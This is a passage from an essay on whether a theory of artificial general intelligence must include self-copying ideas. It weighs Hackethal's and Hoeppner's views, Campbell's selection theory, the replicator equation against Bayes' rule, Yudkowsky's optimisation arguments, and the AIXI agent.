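Goertzel does better in another part of his theory, which arranges procedures in levels. Those at the bottom make predictions, and those above choose among them based on their past accuracy. This is how a child learns that rain often follows thunder. A higher procedure that tracked the prediction "heavy things sink" would rate it lower after the log floated. But the higher procedures must be evaluated too, and because a finite mind can't contain an endless series of them, those at the top must be fixed in advance. Goertzel therefore builds into the mind's structure some of what Hackethal hopes will emerge from copying.

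These levels do involve copying. Suppose a higher procedure detects that one of the procedures it controls works well and another works badly, and makes the bad one imitate the good one. A second higher procedure may also control the bad one, and so gain an imitation of a procedure it never controlled. Part of one control structure is then copied into another, much as sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents. Procedures that work well are imitated more, so they are active replicators in Dawkins's sense.

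Goertzel makes a stronger claim about necessity than Hackethal does. He believes that a system is a mind if and only if it has an efficiently working network of this kind, with both natural selection and the mixing of parts. But he derives this from his own definitions of mind and pattern, and he calls the matching claim about the brain speculative. The condition is therefore a proposal about what to count as a mind, and the book doesn't rule out other designs.

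Goertzel would also have disliked Hackethal's starting point. Earlier in the book, he says that several thinkers made the same mistake when they modelled the mind on the neo-Darwinian synthesis, which he considers "at best inadequate and highly misleading" because it neglects how complex systems organise themselves. He similarly complains that Popper and Campbell talk so much about blind variation that they barely explain how the levels of a mind would work together. This criticism fairly describes what is missing at the pond, where the boy's ideas vary and multiply but have no organisation that would relate the floating log to the rule.

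### What would count as a copy

Even people who like the comparison between thinking and evolution have doubts about whether ideas copy themselves. In his video talk *Intracranial memetics*, Tyler considers what happens to ideas inside a single head. A Christian who is thinking of marrying a Muslim, for example, already knows about both religions, and what matters is which one wins. Tyler finds it fairly obvious that ideas in one head vary and compete for limited resources, but he is much less sure that they reproduce.

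He suggests that if you repeat something a hundred times, your brain probably stores it once and counts the repetitions. Programmers similarly tend to replace repeated code with references to a single shared version. Tyler still thinks we can usefully talk about copying. Someone who plans to buy a present for their mother may then plan to buy one for their father, and the second plan is largely a copy of the first, even if both use the same underlying concepts of "shop" and "present".

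This is good enough for describing a person's thoughts, but the difference between shared parts and separate copies matters for building a mind, because the two behave differently when something changes. If both plans refer to one stored idea of the shop, learning that it has closed changes both at once. If each plan has its own copy, each copy has to be updated, and the plan for father may still be based on the shop being open. People do sometimes drive to their old address after moving house, which may be because an old copy wasn't updated, though it could equally be habit. Mostly, one piece of news changes many plans with no apparent delay, and sharing explains that more easily.

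### Whether "it spread better" can be tested

The claim that an idea lasted because it spread better may only restate that the mind kept it. Biologists have long faced the same objection to the survival of the fittest. They answer that they can often predict which variants will do well from features they can observe beforehand, such as the colour of a moth and of the trees it rests on. Hackethal's theory likewise needs a feature of ideas that determines how fast they copy and that someone can identify before seeing which ideas survive.

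In the pond example, an idea's success depended on how many things it applied to. This suggests that general ideas should displace specific ones. A psychologist could test this by teaching people a general rule and a specific one, then checking which they remembered a month later. But if they remembered the general rule, that would not show that ideas copy themselves, because any theory in which use strengthens a memory predicts the same result, with or without copies.

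Tyler asks whether ideas in one mind mutate rarely enough to avoid a "genetic meltdown", in which copying errors build up faster than selection can remove them. He points out that some childhood memories last a lifetime, so ideas must have at least some resistance to noise.

The theory implies that this resistance should be uneven. Suppose a memory of your grandmother's kitchen makes one new set of copies a day, and one copy in a thousand gets the colour of the walls wrong. If the wrong colour spreads just as well as the right one, selection doesn't correct the error, and after about 693 days only half the copies would still be right. A detail that did affect copying, such as where she hid the biscuits, could last much longer. The more often a memory copies, the sooner it should lose details that don't affect copying.

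Real memories do lose accuracy, which roughly matches the theory's prediction. But many psychologists think that people rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and mistakes can enter during the rebuilding without a second copy. The theory is also too flexible, because it will fit almost any pattern of remembering and forgetting until somebody states how often and how accurately ideas copy. If memories turned out to be more stable than the kitchen example suggests, a defender could say that ideas copy less often or more accurately.

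Evidence from neuroscience about whether brains copy anything would be more direct. Since Hackethal intends the theory for software, it could also be tested without studying brains. Somebody could write the program, state exactly what makes an idea copy itself, leave out any built-in check for truth or consistency, and see whether ideas that detect contradictions appear and take over. If they did, that would answer Hoeppner's objection about criticism.

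## Variation and selection without copying

Hackethal's theory has ideas that copy themselves but no built-in test of whether an idea is right. Donald Campbell, the psychologist whose approach Hoeppner follows, made testing central. He thought every improvement in how well a system fits its surroundings comes from "blind variation and selective retention". The system produces candidates without knowing which will work, and keeps the ones that do. If this is enough to create knowledge, a mind has to store its better ideas but may never have to copy them.

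### Campbell's three conditions

Campbell set out the theory in a 1960 paper on creative thought. *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Campbell, 1997) reprints the central passage, which lists three conditions: something that introduces variation, a consistent process of selection, and "a mechanism for preserving and reproducing the selected variations". The third condition seems to favour replicators, since it requires reproduction as well as preservation. In a 1974 essay, Campbell changed the wording to "preserving and/or propagating", which makes copying optional.

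He may have meant the same thing both times. In 1960 he described a model that he thought underlay both natural selection and problem solving by trial and error, and "reproducing" means something different in each. A gene reproduces when a second copy of it comes into existence. A rat that has learned to press a lever reproduces the response by pressing the lever again, which doesn't require anything in the rat to be copied.

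The third condition, retention, allows improvements to add up. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, changes direction whenever it bumps into something until it reaches food. This is variation and selection, but the paramecium doesn't remember the solution, so it starts over the next time it is hungry. A rat that remembers the way can build on what it found. Campbell noted in 1974 that retention also conflicts with variation. A memory has to change to improve, but it loses earlier improvements if it changes all the time.

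By the end of his life, Campbell regretted having called his approach "evolutionary epistemology" and preferred "selection theory". He thought most people who compared science with evolution had carried over too many details from biology, which he saw as a source of useful analogies but not a "compulsory model". In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Mark Bickhard and Campbell even looked for the same kind of ratchet in self-organisation, the appearance of order without a plan. A theory this broad can hardly require copying. But it is of little use to an engineer, because so many things that are not minds satisfy it.

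### What "blind" means

The most disputed word in the theory is "blind". A search can be blind in Campbell's sense without being random. Suppose you try to open a padlock with three dials by going through its thousand possible codes in order, starting with 000, 001 and 002. The search is orderly, but it is blind because the right code is no more likely to come up at one point than at another, and a failed code gives no clue about which direction to look in next. Radar is blind in the same way, since it sweeps its beam across the sky without information about where the aeroplanes are.

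Campbell's argument for blindness is mostly logical. If you could have worked out an answer from what you already knew, finding it added nothing to your knowledge, so new knowledge has to come from exploring beyond what you could foresee. Suppose a friend tells you that the three-digit code starts with 7. That leaves a hundred codes, and the average number of attempts falls from about 500 to about 50. The hint is knowledge that somebody acquired earlier, and it doesn't help you choose among the remaining codes. For Campbell, only the search through those codes adds anything new.

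This is hard to deny because it is nearly true by definition. How much it explains depends on how much searching remains after the hints are used.

### Tests that stand in for the world

Such hints were important in Campbell's theory because trying things out in the world is slow and often dangerous. A very simple animal finds out that something is poisonous by eating it. An animal with a sense of taste can spit it out, and one with good eyes may not need to touch it. Campbell called these substitutes vicarious selectors, because a test inside the animal stands in for a trial that could kill it.

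An animal that falls ill after eating bitter berries may afterwards refuse anything bitter. Natural selection had long ago favoured animals that found illness unpleasant, and the illness then taught this animal to dislike bitterness. It now tests berries by taste, and this test came from the earlier, more harmful test of illness, which itself came from natural selection. Campbell called this arrangement a nested hierarchy and listed ten levels, from the blundering of single-celled animals to science. One level is the thinking a chimpanzee does when it sees a box and a banana hanging out of reach and tries out moves in its head before making any. *Evolutionary Epistemology* (Heylighen 1995), a summary on a systems theory website, adds that the stored tests can themselves vary, with higher tests selecting among them.

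A substitute test is only as reliable as the regularity it depends on. Vision helps animals avoid obstacles because most things that block their way also block light. Glass is an exception, which is why birds fly into windows.

The hierarchy gives Campbell an answer to Hoeppner's objection to Hackethal, that nothing in a pool of self-copying ideas obviously leads to criticism. If the boy at the pond remembers a floating log, he can use the memory as a test and reject "heavy things sink" without going back to the water, however often the idea has come to mind. This works with one stored idea and one stored memory. But the first test has to come from somewhere. In animals it came from natural selection, which killed the ones that failed, while the designer of an AGI would have to build it in.

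Campbell eventually decided that only these substitutes produce knowledge. He had once counted an organism's adapted shape as knowledge about its environment, but he withdrew this in his last paper as a needless obstacle to talking with philosophers. Under his later usage, genes do not contain knowledge, whereas Deutsch thinks they do. This difference matters to anyone who cites both men as authorities for one theory of knowledge.

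### Selection with one stored candidate

Selection can work with a single candidate, as with the paper aeroplane and its flap. For an example with numbers, take a padlock with five dials of six positions each, which has 7,776 possible codes. The lock is worn, so that you can feel how many of the dials are right, though not which ones. You could open it like this:

1. Turn one dial to a position you haven't tried.
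2. If one more dial is now right, leave it there and go on to the next dial.
3. If one fewer is right, the dial was correct before, so turn it back and go on.
4. If nothing has changed, try another position of the same dial.

This takes at most 25 trials, and about 13 on average. Each turn is as blind as the attempts on the first padlock, but the successes accumulate until you have a code that fits the lock. You only have to remember where one dial was before you moved it.

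The method relies on partial credit. An ordinary padlock is either open or shut, so it gives no credit for a partly correct code, and you would have to try the codes one by one. Using a population of a thousand codes would not help, because selection would have no differences to act on until one of them opened the lock.

A more serious weakness is that the method gets stuck if the way to a better solution leads through a worse one. Campbell saw this in the Logic Theorist, an early AI program by Herbert Simon and his colleagues that searched for proofs. The program kept changes that made a formula more similar to the one it was trying to prove and discarded those that made it less similar. Campbell pointed out that it therefore missed roundabout proofs, which begin by moving away from the target, and added that human problem solvers have the same failing. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that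 May Fail?* (2020), a post on Hoeppner's blog, quotes his comments.

This is a reason to keep several candidates, including some that currently look worse. Whether keeping them is worthwhile is a question of efficiency. But different candidates are not copies of one another, so this isn't yet a reason to include replicators.

### Hoeppner's weights

Hackethal's pool is more complicated than the padlock because it contains many ideas at once, some much more common than others. Hoeppner proposes keeping this feature without the copies. The mind would store each idea once, with a whole number she calls its weight, and add one to that number whenever the idea would have copied itself. She argues that an idea that does well in Hackethal's theory would do equally well in hers, and that the mind would use much less memory.

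Storing each idea once with a weight can take much less space than storing every copy. Suppose a mind holds a total of a thousand instances of three different ideas, and each instance takes a thousand characters to write down. The copies take up a million characters, while the three ideas and their weights take up little more than three thousand.

The saving shrinks as the copies become less accurate. If one character in a thousand is miscopied each time, only about 37 per cent of the copies of a thousand-character idea are perfect. After a few rounds nearly every instance is different and needs its own entry, so the weights save almost nothing unless the mind uses a cleverer method, such as storing only the differences. If one character in a million is miscopied, 99.9 per cent of the copies are perfect and Hoeppner is right about the waste. Her objection is therefore strongest against accurate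 copying, which Dawkins required of a good replicator.

Extra copies also protect against memory failure, which she doesn't consider. If part of the memory fails, a mind with four hundred copies of its best idea will probably still have some left, while a mind that stored the idea once might lose it and keep only its weight. Engineers guard against this with backups, but a few are enough, and the number doesn't have to depend on how good the idea is.

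### Why a number can replace copies

Hoeppner's claim that the two versions behave alike rests on the replicator equation, which also gave the shares of rival ideas after a yes-or-no criticism:

p′ = p × w / w̄

The equation got its name in 1978, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the work of the geneticist R. A. Fisher in the 1920s and 1930s. It takes a list of shares and a list of fitnesses and gives a new list of shares, and despite its name, nothing in it refers to copying.

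Suppose three ideas have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4. The average fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9. After one round of selection, the third idea's share is 0.2 × 4 / 1.9, or about 0.42. The average fitness is then about 2.58, because the fitter ideas are more common.

| | First idea | Second idea | Third idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Share at the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
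| Share after one round | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Share after two rounds | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

In a memory with room for a thousand instances, these shares begin as 500, 300 and 200 copies. In one round, instances of the first idea make no new copies, those of the second make one each, and those of the third make three each. That gives 500, 600 and 800 copies. If the mind then discards 900 of them without favouring any idea, about 263, 316 and 421 remain. With weights, the mind gets the same shares by changing three numbers from 500, 300 and 200 to 500, 600 and 800.

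Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities given evidence, has the same form. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by its likelihood and divided by the average likelihood. Its likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

For example, suppose a shop sells three kinds of bag, in which 20, 40 and 80 per cent of the marbles are red. You have one bag and think the probabilities that it is of each kind are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. You draw a red marble. The likelihoods are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and their average, weighted by your probabilities, is 0.38, so the new probabilities are about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. If you put the marble back and draw another red one, they become about 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65. These are the numbers in the table, because the likelihoods are in the same ratio as the fitnesses and only the ratio matters.

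You can do this with a pencil without making any more copies of the third hypothesis. So even if a mind shifts towards its better ideas exactly as a population of replicators would, that is not evidence that it contains replicators.

When copying is perfect and chance plays no part, a pool of self-copying ideas performs the same calculation as Bayes' rule. This is awkward for followers of Deutsch, who reject Bayes' rule as an account of how knowledge grows. They can reply that an idea's likelihood depends on how well it predicted the evidence, while its fitness in Hackethal's theory depends on how well it spreads. This is true, but it gives little reason to think the pool is a better way to find the truth.

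Critics often point out that Bayes' rule never produces a new hypothesis. A hypothesis you haven't thought of starts with a probability of zero and stays there. Similarly, in the replicator equation, a type that starts with no copies never gains any. New hypotheses and new types have to come from variation, which neither formula includes.

### What the weights must also reproduce

Hoeppner says her version would behave exactly as Hackethal's does. If so, its weights must do several things that copies do automatically.

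The weights must grow in proportion to their size. If the mind added only three to the third idea's weight in each round, one to the second's and nothing to the first's, the third idea would take 50 rounds to catch up with the second and 100 to catch up with the first. In the table it overtakes both in one round, because each of its 200 instances makes three copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes fitness from variation by this multiplying effect. Hoeppner's rule produces the effect only if "each time the idea would normally replicate" counts every instance that would have replicated.

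The mind also needs a reason to lower weights. In Hackethal's theory, ideas compete because memory is limited, and an idea dies out when its last copy disappears. But storing a weight of 800 takes no more memory than storing a weight of 200, so an idea with a weight of one could last indefinitely alongside one with a weight of a billion. To reproduce the competition, the mind would have to limit the total weight and delete any idea whose weight fell to zero. A designer might well prefer to leave out the competition, since a low-weight idea can turn out to be right, but then the two theories would no longer describe the same behavior.

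Copying errors also produce new ideas. In the second round, the 421 instances of the third idea make 1,263 new copies, while the second idea gets 316 new copies and the first gets none. If one copy in a thousand contains an error, the third idea produces about 1.3 variants in that round and the second about 0.3. Hoeppner doesn't explain where variants come from in her version, but they are simple to add. Each time the mind is about to add one to an idea's weight, it could have a one-in-a-thousand chance of instead storing an altered version of the idea with a weight of one. Variants would then arise as often as they do with copying, and from the same ideas.

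Chance also affects small populations. Suppose there is room for only ten instances, and three ideas start with five, three and two copies. After one round of copying they have five, six and eight, so nine of the nineteen must be removed. If these are chosen at random, the third idea has about one chance in eighteen of ending the round with no more copies than it started with, even though it is by far the fittest. If weights followed the equation exactly, the fittest idea's share would always grow. The mind could imitate the effect of chance with little extra computation by drawing a few random numbers each round, though again it is not obvious that a designer would want it to.

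An idea's success can also depend on which other ideas are present. The mind can easily account for this by calculating each idea's fitness from the weights of the others. Models with this dependence can behave chaotically with as few as four types, and a list of weights reproduces the chaos too.

Location is harder to account for, because one number can stand for 421 copies only if the copies are interchangeable. In Goertzel's network, a procedure's success depends on its neighbours. If the same were true of ideas in Hackethal's pool, a copy stored among thoughts about boats might thrive while another among thoughts about cooking disappeared. The mind would then need a separate weight for each idea in each place. Three ideas and a hundred places would require three hundred weights, which is still manageable. But if every copy had its own surroundings, the mind would need as many weights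 as copies.

### What makes the weights change

An idea in Hackethal's theory causes its own copying, whereas a weight stays the same until something changes it. Copying is attractive because selection follows without anyone setting it up, provided that things copy themselves, differ in ways that affect how well they do it, and live where resources are limited. *Universal Selection Theory*, by Campbell's follower Gary Cziko, uses an imagined population of self-replicating entities to introduce the point that selection can appear inevitable. A mind with weights needs a mechanism that detects when an idea would have copied itself and changes its weight.

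But copying needs machinery too. Genes depend on enzymes to copy them, and an idea stored in a computer could copy itself only if it contained instructions for a processor to carry out. If an idea can contain an instruction to copy itself, it can also contain an instruction to add one to its own weight. Copying and weighting therefore both need something that acts on the ideas, but neither needs a central part that decides which ideas are good.

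Many animals seem to have a suitable mechanism, since a rat becomes more likely to repeat a turn that led to food. This makes weights more plausible than a mutation that suddenly enabled ideas to copy themselves. But replacing copying with weights also removes Hackethal's explanation of why people differ from rats. If our ancestors were strengthening their better ideas long before anyone was intelligent, strengthening doesn't explain that difference, and weights provide no other explanation.

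### Whether the replicators have gone

If a mind did everything described above, Hackethal could say that it still contained replicators and merely stored them compactly. A bank can raise a customer's balance from £200 to £800 without putting another £600 in a drawer, and the customer still has the money. In the same way, a weight of 800 might be how this mind stores 800 copies. This description becomes more natural the more closely the programmer matches the behaviour of copies, with a limit on the total weight and random losses in small populations. An explanation of why the program drew those random numbers would have to mention the population it was simulating.

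This reply works only if the goal is to reproduce Hackethal's pool exactly. A designer who wants a working mind would keep the pool's useful parts and drop the rest. No population of copies would correspond to a mind that never lost a good new idea by accident and never deleted an unpopular one. Describing that mind's weights as compact replicators would be as misleading as describing the probabilities of the three kinds of bag that way.

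A better reason to think that Hoeppner hasn't removed replicators altogether is that when the mind alters an idea and stores the result beside the original, most of the original exists twice. Ideas with more weight are altered this way more often, and they gained that weight because of their own features. So ideas leave imperfect copies, and their features affect how many. This makes them, or at least the parts that don't change, replicators in Dawkins's sense. Hoeppner's proposal removes the exact copies, which only added to a count, and keeps the inexact ones.

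A mind could avoid these as well. It could change its ideas in place, but then it would lose the old version each time. Or it could store a variant as a note of what to change in the original, which would let it compare the old and new ideas without duplicating the part they share. It is therefore hard to maintain that a mind must contain replicators, although a programmer might still find copying simpler.

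The growth of successful ideas, the loss of unsuccessful ones and the production of variants also follow from the weights. This removes most of the support for Hackethal's claim that copying explains things about the mind that we could not otherwise explain as well. The remaining support is that copying in a limited memory would produce the competition automatically. This might matter for explaining how a mind could arise without a designer, but an AGI has a designer.

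### Whether creative thought varies blindly

Most of Campbell's critics object to his claim that variation is blind, not to his theory's neglect of copying. In *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, Christophe Heintz argues that the processes that produce scientific ideas are connected to those that determine whether the ideas succeed. Newton developed calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and other people adopted it partly because it was useful there. Scientists also share much background knowledge with their colleagues, which affects both the ideas that occur to them and the ideas their colleagues find convincing. Genetics has no such connection, because mutations arise through molecular processes unrelated to what makes an organism reproduce successfully.

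Heintz also doubts that blind search is practical for brains, since an animal facing a predator can't go through thousands of possibilities. Campbell knew this, and allowed for rules of thumb and inborn expectations that narrow the search. Heintz responds that these shortcuts then provide nearly all of the explanation. He adds that Campbell relied too much on famous scientists' accounts of sudden discovery, such as the mathematician Henri Poincaré's. Brains evolved to deal with everyday problems, so Heintz finds it implausible that they began with blind search and added the shortcuts later.

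One of Campbell's two replies to this sort of criticism was that the shortcuts are products of earlier blind variation and selection. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* (1991) likewise postulates that all non-blind variation must have such a history. Heintz accepts this for abilities that evolved biologically, but not for skills that people learn, because he doubts that learning works by blind variation. Even if a shortcut did originate this way, that doesn't show how it works now. Someone may have discovered long division through years of trial and error, but a calculator that uses it isn't searching for anything. An engineer could likewise install a shortcut without repeating the search that produced it.

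The other reply was that every shortcut still contains some blind variation. Heintz treats this as a psychological claim and thinks little evidence supports it. The logical argument about the padlock does help Campbell here. Newton's aim of solving problems in mechanics made useful ideas more likely, but he couldn't know from that aim which idea would succeed, just as you can't work out a lock's code from wanting to open it. So some of his search was probably still blind. Heintz can accept that and still say the blind part was small. He and Campbell disagree mostly about how much of the search is blind, and nobody can settle that by defining terms.

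Campbell's followers also disagree about what counts as blind. Nielson reads him as saying that a rule of thumb is blind if it might fail, even when a program applies it in a fixed way. According to the reply posted on Hoeppner's blog, the rule isn't blind, because it uses existing knowledge, and only the program's search among the options the rule leaves is blind. The passage under discussion supports this second reading. Campbell contrasts applying what is already known with "a blind generation of alternatives", which would make little sense if both were blind. Nielson's reading would also make the theory very hard to test, because almost any rule might fail.

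Simonton (2013) argues in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that the dispute has lasted so long because neither side defined "creativity" or "blindness". He describes an idea by how likely it was to occur to the person, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. If a friend has told you the whole code of the padlock, you are certain to try it and you know that it will work, so using it isn't creative. If you try an unlikely code without knowing whether it is right, and the lock opens, your success was blind. Most thinking lies somewhere between the two. Simonton concludes that the more creative an idea is, the less its author could see in advance that it would work. His definitions make the dispute clearer, but if not knowing in advance is part of what we mean by creativity, then the link between creativity and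 blindness follows from the definition and isn't evidence about how people think.

The psychologist Liane Gabora also denies that creative thought works by blind variation. One reason to doubt it is that people often don't have distinct candidates to choose from. Someone writing a tune may start with a vague sense of how it should go and make it more definite by humming it. It is hard to say what the variants are, or when the writer selects one. A defender of Campbell can answer that each attempt at humming is a trial, which the writer keeps or changes according to how it sounds. This fits the single-candidate version of his theory quite well, and much better than it fits a population of competing copies, because a tune can't be copied accurately until it is definite.

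Heintz also objects to retention, which he takes to mean replication. He argues that scientists rarely copy ideas faithfully when they learn them from one another. This may be a good objection to theories in which science consists of replicators, but it doesn't refute Campbell's theory, because his 1974 wording requires only that something preserve the selected variations.

The dispute about blindness affects Hackethal more than Hoeppner. In Hackethal's theory, new ideas come from copying errors, and an error is about as blind as variation can be. The boy at the pond got from "stones sink" to "heavy things sink" by a single mistake, but it was a surprisingly apt one, because it replaced stones with a wider class that includes them. If the mistake had changed one letter at random, there would have been 250 possible results. A few of them are English, such as "scones sink" and "stones sing",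 but none is a generalisation about heavy things. To make the useful mistake likely, the copying process would have to operate on concepts and use information about which ones are related.

Defenders can point out that biological variation is partly constrained too, since the way an organism develops makes some changes much more likely than others. Copying in a mind might similarly have come to make useful kinds of errors. But Hackethal would have to explain that as well, and much of the errors' usefulness would come from the knowledge that shaped them. If a mind stores each idea once and varies it in a separate step, the designer can let that step use anything the mind already knows, including that stones are heavy.

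## Theories of intelligence that contain no evolution

Hackethal, Hoeppner and Campbell disagree about copying, but they all describe thinking as a kind of evolution. Others see evolution and intelligence as two different ways of finding things that work. If the others are right, a theory of AGI could leave out variation and selection as well as replicators.

### Working backwards from a goal

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for this view since the early 2000s. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he treats natural selection and intelligence as two kinds of optimisation, which he defines as hitting a very small target in a large space of possibilities. A car is such a target, since almost any other arrangement of its parts would be useless for travel. Two processes can both hit small targets but work in very different ways.

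Natural selection has no foresight, so it builds something complicated only if each step is an advantage at the time. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes human intelligence as including the ability to imagine an outcome and reason backwards to the actions that would produce it. Suppose you want to be at the airport by nine. The train takes forty minutes and the station is fifteen minutes' walk away, so you leave at five past eight. You reach this answer without trying any other departure times.

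In a 2007 essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky quantifies the limits of natural selection. A mutation that gives its bearers 3 per cent more children has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading, and if it does, it takes about 768 generations to reach everyone in a population of 100,000. Natural selection is even less likely to produce parts that depend on each other. Suppose a second mutation gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to animals that already have the first. Its chance of spreading is 10 per cent if every animal has the first, but 0.1 per cent if only one in a hundred does. A programmer, by contrast, can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

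The slowness of genetic evolution is no problem for Hackethal. At 25 years per generation, 768 generations take about 19,000 years, but ideas that copied themselves ten times a second would complete them in 77 seconds. The point about interdependent parts is a harder problem for him, because fast copying doesn't make two errors more likely to occur together when neither is useful alone.

However, Yudkowsky doesn't explain how people design interdependent parts. He mentions "goal-directed backward chaining" but says this is hand-waving. You can easily reason backwards to a departure time because you already know how long the train takes. Someone who wants to know why stars shine can't work backwards from the goal of having an explanation, since the goal doesn't indicate which explanation is right. They still have to search for it, and that search could be evolutionary.

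Yudkowsky makes a more general argument in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. A claim about all minds whose design fits into a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. "Every AGI contains replicators" is such a claim. The number of possible minds is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't refute a claim that follows from a definition. All even numbers are divisible by two, even though there are infinitely many of them. Defenders of replicators think their claim follows from what it is to create knowledge, so an opponent needs a counterexample.

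### AIXI

The clearest counterexample is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. In each cycle the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It starts out knowing nothing about its environment, except that some computer program could generate the observations and rewards. As Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it, the agent in effect does the following:

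1. Consider every possible program that might be generating the environment.
2. Eliminate those that would have produced different observations or rewards from the ones received so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits.
4. For each available action, work out the total future reward under each program, assuming sensible choices later on, and average these totals using the weights.
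5. Take the action with the highest average.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed the weights in the 1960s. A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. Simple explanations therefore count for more, but the agent never discards a complicated one that fits the evidence.

When only one action remains, the rule is short enough to write out. The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest score:

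score(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × r(q, a)

The sum runs over every program *q* that fits the history, ℓ(q) is the length of *q*, and r(q, a) is the reward *q* would give for *a*.

In a simple example, a machine has two buttons, and the agent has pressed only the left one, which paid £1 each time. Only two programs are considered, and both fit this history because in each the left button pays £1. The right button pays nothing in the first program, which is three bits long, and £3 in the second, which is five bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The two programs have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, which give them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

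If the agent has one press left, pressing left earns £1 and pressing right earns an average of 60p (0.2 × £3), so it presses left. If it has ten presses left, pressing left every time earns £10. Pressing right first has a 0.2 chance of earning £30 over the ten presses and a 0.8 chance of earning £9 after one wasted press. That averages £13.20, so the agent presses right. If the right button pays nothing, the agent eliminates the longer program and switches to the left button. If the right button pays £3, it eliminates the shorter program.

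The agent experiments when it has time to benefit from the result, although its definition contains no separate rule about curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, makes this point about AIXI in general.

Nothing in AIXI's definition copies itself. Some of the programs may describe worlds that contain replicators, since an agent surrounded by rabbits would need to predict that they breed. Hutter also thinks AIXI would probably copy itself if it expected the copies to be useful. But these replicators would be part of what the agent believes or something it might build, rather than part of how it thinks.

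AIXI keeps one element of evolution, because it eliminates hypotheses that fail. It has no variation, in the sense of producing new hypotheses, because it starts with all of them.

### What AIXI proves

AIXI is a complete formal theory of general intelligence that contains no replicators. So the claim that any theory of AGI must include them is false if taken literally, unless AIXI is not really a theory of general intelligence.

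AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent gets more reward on average over all computable environments, when those environments are given Solomonoff's weights. The weights depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. If the two programs in the example swapped lengths, the agent would press the right button even with a single press left.

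The standard defence is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that with a badly chosen set of weights, AIXI may never come to act optimally. For example, the weights might give a probability of 0.9 to a program in which pressing the right-hand button ends all payments for ever. With ten presses left, the agent expects less than £2 from pressing right and £10 from pressing left. It therefore always presses left and never finds out that pressing right would not have ended the payments.

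Another problem is that AIXI can't understand itself. Yudkowsky called it "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power, because it couldn't recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who had worked on the theory with Hutter, asked for a proof in the comments below Yudkowsky's essay. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, now list a related problem among the theory's shortcomings. AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so no environment it considers contains AIXI. This matters if an AGI has to be able to explain anything that can be explained, because that should include how it works. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their own environment.

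No computer can run AIXI either. To eliminate programs, the agent has to know what each would output, but some run forever without producing the next output, and no general method identifies them all. Hutter proposed a restricted version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length *l* and runs each for a time *t*. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* claims that AIXItl is still more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. But even with a limit of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in ordinary text, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs to check. A computer checking a billion a second would need about 80 trillion years.

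One of the more practical approximations is a program called MC-AIXI-CTW, which by 2012 had learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules. It combined a method from data compression with a search through possible future moves. These games are very small worlds, though, and Genewein and colleagues say that practical, scalable algorithms derived from the theory remain elusive. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine.

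AIXI therefore leaves untouched the practical version of the claim, that nobody could afford to build an AGI without replicators.

### Deutsch's objection about new guesses

AIXI learns by Bayes' rule, which Deutsch thinks can't explain creativity. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he considers how our ancestors learned skills by imitation. A child who sees an adult cut a groove in some wood and collect dry kindling has to guess what the adult is trying to do. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating "cannot generate novel guesses" about this and can only adjust or choose among the guesses the child already has.

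This is true of any Bayesian reasoner with a limited list of hypotheses, but Solomonoff's list contains every computable hypothesis, each with a weight above zero. A theory whose program is 1,000 bits longer than its rival's starts out 2^1000 times less probable. Each time the longer theory correctly predicts something with certainty and the shorter one gives it only an even chance, that ratio halves. After 1,000 such observations, the two theories are equally probable.

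Deutsch could answer that having every guess on a list is not the same as thinking of one. A list of all thousand codes for a padlock contains the right code, but someone with the list still doesn't know which one it is. I think this is correct, and the objection then becomes about how to reach good guesses before the universe ends, because generating new ones is easy. A program could write out every string of bits in order of length, starting with 0, 1, 00 and 01. Just by counting, without copying any earlier guess, it would eventually reach the code for any computable theory, including ones nobody has thought of.

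Deutsch probably wouldn't object to this framing, because he describes seeking understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to exhaust. His objection then concerns how much computation the search takes. Bayes' rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to consider first, so a real mind that used it would need some other process to propose them, which might or might not involve copying.

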